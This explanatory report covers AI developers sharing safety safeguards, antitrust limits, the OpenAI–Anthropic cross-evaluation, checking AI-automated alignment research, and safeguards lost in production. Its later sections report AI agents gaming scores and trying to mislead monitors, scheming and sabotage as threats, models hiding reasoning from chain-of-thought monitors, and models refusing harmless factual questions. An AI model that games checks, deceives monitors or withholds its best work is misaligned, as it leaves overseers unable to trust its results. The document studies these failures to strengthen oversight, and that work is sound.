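Readers of a paper don't see the failed runs or dropped benchmarks behind it. A safeguard's effects may take years to appear, or never appear, because an attack that a filter prevents leaves little trace and another safeguard might have stopped it anyway. When contributions overlap, even perfect measurements leave the credit unclear. Suppose two members each offer a classifier that would take B from 90% to 93% on its own, and the two together take it to 93.5%. Whichever B installs first appears to add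 three points and the other half a point, though they are equally good.

A company can lose the most by sharing its most useful research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes models more helpful to users, so a company that shares an improvement to it may help its competitors sell a better product. A frank study of how A's classifier fails would be valuable to B, but also to attackers and to B's sales staff. Members are therefore likely to start by sharing results that won't help their competitors or embarrass their own company, and these may not be their best work.

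### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

AI developers do have a pool of a limited kind. In March 2025, all the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share certain safety information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways round a model's safeguards
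- threats, such as the people or methods behind attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help develop biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six participating members. It also lists nine purposes for which a member may use the information it receives. All nine concern safety or security, and they include improving safeguards, designing evaluations and doing safety research.

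This scope only partly covers A's classifier. A list of prompts that defeat the classifier is clearly a vulnerability. The classifier itself, or the method for training it, does not clearly fit any of the three categories, but the Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had shared "enhanced safety protocols" as well as collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on prompts about biology and cybersecurity that could serve good or bad ends.

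In its public accounts of the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum describes no check on the quality of contributions and no minimum contribution from members. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, observes that very few details of the mechanism are public. The Forum does recognise the danger of "low-value noise", meaning information that arrives without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient. Its remedy is to define narrowly what members share and to send it to the teams that work on the problem.

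A narrow scope may solve more of the quality problem than it seems to. B can test a shared jailbreak on its own model in minutes, so one that doesn't work wastes little time, whereas judging a new training method could take months. But a narrow scope doesn't stop a member from keeping its best jailbreaks to itself, because the other members don't know what it has found.

The Frontier Model Forum calls the first year's results promising and says the sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. It gives no figures and does not identify the improvements, so outsiders can't tell whether they are closer to A's 35 points or B's three. Extending the arrangement to other AI companies, as planned, could matter more than further exchange among the six, since companies with weaker safeguards have more to gain.

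Members also contribute money. The Forum has allocated more than $10 million to research through a partnership with the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). One product was the Virology Capability Test, which other developers can use to evaluate their models. The total allocated doesn't measure the quality of the research or how much it reduced risk.

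### Why developers keep safety research private

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways of using human feedback and 24% were about interpreting models' internal workings. Only one involved deliberately building models with bad behaviours to study them. None dealt with risks from interactions between AI systems, or with controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

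These counts are two years old, and AuditBench, with its 56 deliberately flawed models, shows that the mix of research has changed. They also cover only published papers, so a category with few papers might be one that companies neglect or one that they keep secret. To allow for this, Delaney and colleagues considered what a company gains from each kind of research and identified three incentives: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and a more useful product. Research on human feedback is especially good for making products more useful, which may help explain why there was so much of it.

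They say a company might not publish because competitors, attackers or foreign governments could use the work, or because writing a paper takes time that researchers may prefer to spend on something else. The risk from attackers is greater for research on resisting attacks than for research on interpreting models.

These reasons call for different responses. A company worried about attackers could share the work privately with other developers, which the Forum's agreement allows for vulnerabilities. That would not reassure a company worried about competitors, because those developers are its competitors.

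The 2024 survey was meant to help governments and charities avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. A result's value to B likewise depends on how much it adds to what companies would do anyway. A modest study in a neglected area may add more than an excellent one on a problem that every large developer is already working on.

### Antitrust limits on sharing

Antitrust law protects competition, so agreements between competitors are suspect. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

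If A simply gave B its classifier, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that rule for qualifying joint research and limits damages to the actual loss rather than triple the loss. The companies would take a much bigger risk if they agreed to hold back new models until both had installed the classifier. A court could see this as a restriction on output, which the Act expressly excludes from its protection.

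The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's blog post, reports that the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. Felstead argues that this kind of uncertainty deters cautious companies even from collaborations that courts would allow.

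Developers disagree about how serious the obstacle is. Anthropic proposed a limited waiver in September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for the safety talks it was then holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several current and former enforcers have taken a similar view. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the largest companies from new rivals.

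Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Bloomberg's unnamed source said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) also reported an attempt to add such an exemption.

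In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a Supreme Court decision on professional engineers and doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all. The question was about coordinated releases, which are a harder case than sharing a classifier.

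The law seems to leave considerable room for sharing technical information. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Mondaq considers that statement a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities. But it is only a model, and agency guidance does not stop private parties from suing.

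Measuring the value of a shared result may carry more legal risk than sharing it. Estimating what A's classifier is worth to B requires knowing B's costs, its rate of wrongly refused requests and the delay to its products. Competitors should be wary of exchanging information about costs and plans. An independent body could collect the figures from each company and publish only a total, which would probably reduce the risk.

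### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

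The testers used each company's commercial API. Each company switched off or relaxed some of the filters outside its models, because these would have blocked the tests. Anthropic's researchers could not use evaluations that required reading the models' private reasoning. The companies had already released every model tested. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise, but neither company gave that as a reason.

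Most of Anthropic's evidence came from an AI agent that played users in invented situations. For the main misuse scores, the agent held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns with the models, and Claude Opus 4 scored the transcripts. The researchers found no model "egregiously misaligned". They judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved overall as Anthropic's own models, although o4-mini did worse than o3 on several measures, including misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the researchers expected to help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when the system prompt encouraged it. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy.

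OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a system prompt well when a user tried to override it, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests that used invented scenarios to induce deception or sabotage, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour.

The companies seemed to reach opposite conclusions about refusals, but their findings can both be true because they tested different kinds of requests. Anthropic tested requests in high-stakes situations, and o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, and the Claude models refused as many as 70% of them, while o3 refused far fewer. The Claude models often declined to answer when unsure, and o3 more often gave a wrong answer. Someone who read only one of the reports could easily have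 gotten the wrong idea of which company's models refuse too much.

Each company's tests also reflected experience with its own models. Anthropic ran many of its tests through software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. OpenAI had developed most of its deception tests against its own smaller reasoning models. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

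The exercise could not show how safe either company's products were. Bowman and colleagues chose to study the models alone. They write that many of their findings will not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have additional instructions and filters, and that safeguards outside the model may block much of the misuse they observed. A good result also could not show whether the filters that the companies had relaxed were working for ordinary users.

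The exercise's value to the two companies is also hard to judge. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's criticisms generally matched its existing research priorities, and that it had already found similar results on the strengths of its reasoning models. Outside confirmation may have made its staff more confident, but a company changes its plans very little in response to a finding it already has. Both companies later reported improvements in newer models, but neither showed that the exercise had caused them. Anthropic did say that it learned about limitations in its models and improved its testing tools.

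Bowman and colleagues expect coordinated exercises of this kind to remain a small part of their work, because they take a lot of organising and the testers often lack experience with the other company's models. They think publishing test materials may be easier to expand. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run but wanted more standardisation.

### Ways to assess a contribution

B can measure what A's classifier is worth to it most directly by trying it. B would collect dangerous answers from its own model, including some that its filter had missed, and run them through its safeguards with and without A's classifier. B would also run the classifier on ordinary traffic, recording scores without blocking anything, to count the harmless requests the classifier would have refused.

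Detecting a small improvement takes a large trial. With a couple of dozen answers in each group, A could show an improvement from 60% to 95%. To detect a rise from 90% to 93% with 80% power, B would need about 1,350 answers in each group if it used separate sets, or a few hundred if it ran the same answers through both arrangements. Wrong refusals may be harder to measure. If B receives 100 million harmless requests a year, the 10,000 extra refusals in the example amount to one in 10,000, so a sample of 100,000 requests would contain about ten extra refusals.

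B may also have reasons to misreport the result. It would want to understate the benefit if it had to pay A, and to overstate it if it wanted to advertise its safety. An outside body could reduce the problem by choosing the test answers and keeping them secret from both companies. Even an honest trial wouldn't show that B kept the classifier running afterwards, though attestation might help show that.

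Felstead lists joint testing and cross red-teaming, in which developers attack each other's systems, as possible forms of collaboration. Felstead recommends them for finding dangers and blind spots, which is different from deciding how much credit a contributor deserves. The 2025 exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic was a step toward such collaboration, but they tested whole models rather than a safeguard that one had given to the other.

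Navaie makes a more specific proposal for independent replication, which is hostile replication of major safety claims. This would catch a member that met its quota with false results, but not one that contributed true but useless results, because a replication on A's model doesn't show what B already has. It could still be a sensible first stage, since B has little reason to pay for a trial of a classifier that an independent team has already broken.

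Prizes for measured effect would address usefulness, but they are more speculative. They would pay A according to how much its classifier helped other companies. At $200 for each extra dangerous answer blocked in a year, A would earn $60,000 from B's adoption and $700,000 from adoption by a developer that went from 60% to 95%. The closest proposals would instead pay people to find faults. Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that people be rewarded for reporting flaws, and Navaie suggests that funders reserve money for attempts to refute prominent results.

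This would encourage A to help the companies with the weakest safeguards, where its effort would probably do the most good. But an adopter could weaken its own filter before the trial and split the larger prize with A. The formula would also count a slightly dangerous answer the same as a catastrophic one, and would pay nothing for a negative result that saved every other developer a year's work. A sponsor could reduce some of these problems by using earlier records to set each company's starting point and by delaying part of the payment until a second trial a year later, after attackers have had a chance to adapt.

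## Checking safety research produced by AI systems

Developer A may not need its own staff to improve its classifier. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, can now search the literature, write code, train small models and write up their findings. A team of agents could produce a hundred new methods for A in a weekend, and somebody would have to check which ones work.

Qualified reviewers were already scarce. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Submissions have since grown so fast that many papers go to reviewers who know little about the subject.

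Agents are unlikely to speed up all research equally. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what an experiment implies is fuzzy. The paper's main concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Research on alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, includes many such tasks. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they use indirect tests and then judge how much those tests reveal.

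### Anthropic's study of ten failures

An agent can try many versions of a method if a computer scores each one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, applied this approach to ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model processes), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

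For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain a small open model, tried each for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip, and shared their results. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five safety benchmarks. On each benchmark, it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

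closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a benchmark would have closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. The program also disqualified methods that significantly worsened general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

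For each failure, the study kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the original model on it in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues then used the scores on these held-out benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so those scores were no longer an independent test of the chosen method. They ran a separate test with Petri, the automated auditing program, and the chosen methods did better than the original models for almost every failure and length of conversation. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The results did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark.

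Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The humans each submitted a written idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents revised their methods after every score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had only a low score to beat. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for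 promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

Reviewers would still have a lot to do under that arrangement. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, so five agents running for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the chips. Having a researcher spend one hour reading about each of 150 methods would cost $22,500 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Reviewers don't need to study every failed method closely, but choosing which ones to read takes judgement.

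Chen and colleagues used other copies of Claude Opus 4.8 for much of the checking. One monitor read each method's code before training, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. After the runs, a further check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor, with some cases counted twice. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported as its best. Because the monitors and the agents were the same model, they may have shared blind spots.

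An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claimed that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version drops that phrase and removes "reliably" from the title. The change is sensible because people still chose and interpreted the benchmarks.

### Whether the gains reach a production model

Anthropic had tried automated research on a different problem earlier in 2026. Its April summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), considers whether language models can help alignment research keep up with the models' rapid improvement. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the full account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

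People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. To imitate this, researchers have a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. They measure the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels scores 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

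The improvement did not carry over to a production-scale model. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods (PGR 0.78) on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training software, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of getting the model's preferences was too crude, and they tried only one method, so others might transfer. But a developer that adopted this method because of its published score would have seen no measurable gain.

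The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they found correct labels by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. On coding problems, they ran the programs they were meant to judge. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets. When they tested two methods this way, one worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other failed on coding.

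The August study came closer to a production test. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This is a good result for about 2,400 training examples. But the agent had been working to raise that same Petri score, so the result is weaker evidence than the held-out results on the small models.

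### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that no program could grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about controlling a model's persona and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to answer each question. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

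The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced complete papers. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data, dense writing and a lack of new ideas. In one paper, the agent tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

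Many of the problems came from the agents' poor judgement about what to do next. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run of the data-detection question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways.

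Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approaches, and several of the original authors are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They plan to repeat the work with newer models. Even so, the results differ sharply from Anthropic's, although Claude Opus 4.8 powered the main agents in both studies. The agents failed when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, though they had succeeded when they had a score to improve.

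Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, so the reviewers had to judge the quality of honest work. The reviews took experts days, which is one reason the study covered only two papers.

### Bad evaluation and deliberate sabotage

Automated research can mislead people even if the model isn't working against them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluation failures from what he calls scheming. In an evaluation failure, people cannot tell good research from bad, so they may reward work that fits their assumptions or exploits a flaw in the test. A scheming model undermines the research to gain power, either by sabotaging it or by withholding its best work.

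A developer cannot tell which problem it has from an AI system's dishonesty alone. Some of Anthropic's agents tried to deceive a monitor, apparently to get a better score. Carlsmith would count that as an evaluation failure, which better tests might fix.

Scheming is harder to deal with. A reviewer can normally learn something from how a model was trained and how it behaves on tasks with known answers, but a scheming model might behave well on those tasks and sabotage the ones that people can't check. Carlsmith therefore wants much stronger checks on the research itself if scheming is possible. He thought the models of 2025 were quite unlikely to be scheming.

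Bowkis and colleagues argue that evaluation failures could be catastrophic by themselves. Training a model to win human approval tends to leave in place the errors that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false, the chance is at least 5%.

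### Whether checking is easier than producing

One reply is that people can often recognise a good solution they could not have found. Wen and colleagues report that they understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. Carlsmith is optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof, because science has a fairly good record with such research. He is less confident about conceptual work, such as arguments about how a future model might behave, which people can evaluate only by thinking and debating.

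This reply is strongest for a claim such as "this training method reduces sycophancy", because a reviewer can run the method again. It is weaker for a claim that a new model is safe, because that claim depends on judgements about many experiments. The Kirgis study's results for AI reviewers are also inconclusive. The reviewers' final verdicts were mostly "weak reject", milder than the experts' verdicts, and because both papers were bad, the study couldn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

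Researchers can also test checking methods on cases with known answers, as with the planted faults in AuditBench. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research that is too recent for the model to have learned, or giving non-experts a problem that experts can grade. They also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them. These tests would show which review methods work on known errors, but they cannot guarantee that the same methods will work on errors that even experts would miss.

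### What a reviewer would need to receive

If A's agents produce a new version of the classifier, a finished paper is not enough to check it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that automate research from idea to paper. Both sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning it in the paper. A language model looking for such flaws was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the logs and code.

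The reviewer needs the exact code, training data and classifier file to repeat the result. A rule from Anthropic's August study is also useful. Each agent had to describe its method before training, and the system froze the description so that the agent could not change it to suit the result.

Logs show how the agents reached the result, but they can be too long for people to read in full, so Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor. A person could check the monitor by reading a random sample of the logs it cleared. If they read 100 of the 1,562 cleared logs and found no cheating, the cleared logs could still include up to about 45 cases of cheating, at 95% confidence, which is more than the monitor caught.

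The reviewer also needs a record of every failed attempt and of how many times the agents submitted something for scoring. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, but random noise in their scores has a standard deviation of three points. The highest-scoring method would appear about eight points better than average by luck alone. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer could similarly submit many AI-written papers to a conference and announce only the acceptances. Agents' software can record every failed attempt automatically, which is an advantage over human researchers.

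Finally, someone other than A should hold a set of test questions that neither A nor its agents have used. For the classifier, these should include unfamiliar wordings and answers from several companies' models. The reviewer should run the test once, after A has finalized the method. If A can revise the classifier and retry until it passes, the held-out test becomes another benchmark for the agents to exploit, and the reviewer will need a new test.

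## How a stated safeguard goes missing in production

Even if a held-out test confirms that developer A's classifier works, the classifier helps developer B's customers only if it acts on their requests. After B makes a written promise, several teams make decisions, often months apart, that affect how the product handles live requests. Each decision can make the product differ a little more from what B promised, and the total difference can become large without anyone lying.

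### From the policy to the request

Suppose B's safety policy promises to apply A's classifier to B's "most capable models". That promise is conditional, as are those in many published safety frameworks, which require a company to add a safeguard only once the company itself judges that a model has crossed some capability threshold. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework. Karnofsky said the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

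Somebody at B then has to turn the policy into a specification that engineers can implement. The specification has to list the topics and languages the classifier covers, the score at which it blocks an answer, and which users are exempt. A customer who reads the policy would probably assume that it covers answers in Hindi, but the specification, which customers rarely see, might list only English.

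The code may not do what the specification requires, or may do it only most of the time. If the classifier is slow to respond, B's software must either hold the answer back or release it unscored. Releasing it keeps the product fast, but the most answers will then go unscored when the servers are busiest.

Settings can change how a deployed system behaves even when the model and code stay the same. Brundage and colleagues list system prompts, filters, tool access, memory, rate limits and monitoring thresholds, among others. These can vary between users and with the time of day. Routing can also cause errors, because the software may send a request to an older server, or to a cheaper model that the classifier was never fitted to.

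Finally, B offers its model in several places, and the earlier steps may have gone differently in each. The figures in this example are invented.

| Where B offers the model | Share of requests | Share the classifier can block | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application | 60% | 100% | None |
| Interface for programmers | 25% | 96% | Some requests go to older servers |
| Cloud partner | 10% | 0% | The partner has installed the classifier but only records its scores |
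| Versions for particular customers | 4% | 50% | Some contracts allow looser filters, and some customers run the model in their own data centres |
| B's own staff | 1% | 0% | Staff use unreleased models with wider permissions |

B could truthfully report that the classifier covers 86% of requests, but attackers can choose where to send theirs. If half of all dangerous requests came through the cloud partner and the rest were spread across the other places in the usual proportions, the classifier would cover only about 48% of the dangerous ones. A verifier therefore needs the coverage figure for each place as well as the total.

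### Four ways to misjudge a company from one of its parts

An auditor can examine part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. A developer typically has many systems at once, including preview builds for partners, models adjusted for one customer, and internal research models. An auditor who checked only B's chat application would find complete coverage and could easily assume the cloud partner had it too.

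Configuration drift means that the deployed settings or software differ from what the auditor examined, because they changed after the check or were already different. Suppose an auditor confirms in March that B's classifier blocks any answer scoring above 0.5, and in April an engineer raises the threshold to 0.8. The product now lets through answers that it blocked in March, but the classifier file is the same, so its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) still matches the one in the audit report. The settings may already differ at the time of the check if the auditor tests a staging system, a private copy that engineers use before release.

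A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts works well. B's model and classifier might each handle a single conversation well, but someone could spread a dangerous project over several conversations, none of which looks alarming. A system can also be safer than its model, since filters outside the model may block misuse that a test of the model alone reveals.

Mismatched security boundaries occur when a company guards its public product better than the assets behind it. B might check every user's identity and limit request rates, yet store its weights on a poorly protected research server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the classifier. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two leading developers have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and that there are probably other cases the public doesn't know about.

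They conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. That takes a lot of access and time, but a narrow audit can still be useful if the auditors report what they left out.

### Mistakes, exceptions and broken promises

When a safeguard isn't running as stated, the reason affects what a customer should conclude. The company may have mistakenly believed the safeguard was running. It may have made a deliberate exception, perhaps one that was well justified and publicly documented. Or it may have broken its promise by knowingly doing less than it said. Outsiders usually have to rely on the company's account to tell which of these happened.

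OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the cloud version of Codex, a tool that lets an AI agent write and run software, runs in an isolated container with network access off by default. It also clearly states that users can turn access on for a project, either for chosen sites or for the whole internet. Those who run Codex on their own computers can also approve commands outside its sandbox. The statement "Codex has no network access" therefore describes only the default setting, and many actual sessions don't match it.

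Anthropic reported a different kind of exception in its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, saying that automated monitoring covered most but not all of its staff's use of AI agents. A reader who learned only that Anthropic monitors internal use might have assumed that the monitoring covered all of it.

### Faults that Anthropic's checks missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. None involved a safeguard, but they show how far a model in production can depart from what its developer intends. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and says it aims for the same quality whether customers use its own service, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

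On 5 August, Anthropic's software began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how the software spread work among servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many more, because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server.

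The rate of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A verifier testing through Vertex AI would have needed more than 250,000 requests, on average, to encounter a misrouted one. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own service and Vertex AI, and until 18 September to reach Bedrock.

The other two faults came from changes in late August. One made the model insert odd characters, such as Thai or Chinese ones in an English answer. The other arose because engineers removed a December 2024 workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips. An engineer could remove a safeguard in the same way, believing it was redundant.

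Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, and releases changes to a small group first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual ones and didn't investigate until late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

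A missing safeguard would probably be harder to notice than a fault that produces broken code. Programmers complain when their code doesn't work, but someone who gets a dangerous answer that a filter should have stopped has little reason to report it. Ordinary users would see no difference, except perhaps fewer refusals. Anthropic took weeks to diagnose a problem that its customers were complaining about, and a developer whose filter had silently stopped working would not get such complaints.

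### Training that exposed the models' reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can search this text for signs that the model intends to do something harmful. But if training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out the parts that would cause concern. The monitor would still run as described but catch less. Developers who want to rely on the reasoning therefore try to hide it from the software that assigns rewards.

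Anthropic's April risk update states that the company does not train against its models' chains of thought, with two exceptions. First, some training data had gone through filters that could see earlier models' reasoning. Second, a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of the episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. These episodes came from office tasks, tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

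*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that this error was part of a pattern. A separate technical error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in far fewer episodes, and Claude Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed earlier, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid the practice. Redwood thinks inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward software received would probably have caught the larger error.

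If 8% of examples contain the fault, a random sample of 100 will include at least one faulty example more than 99.9% of the time. For the smaller error, which affected fewer than one example in 10,000, the chance is under 1%. The person inspecting the sample would also have to know that visible reasoning counts as a fault. Redwood Research says it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic. It adds that Anthropic's risk assessment did not depend much on being able to monitor the reasoning, so these errors may not reflect how carefully the company treats its more central safeguards.

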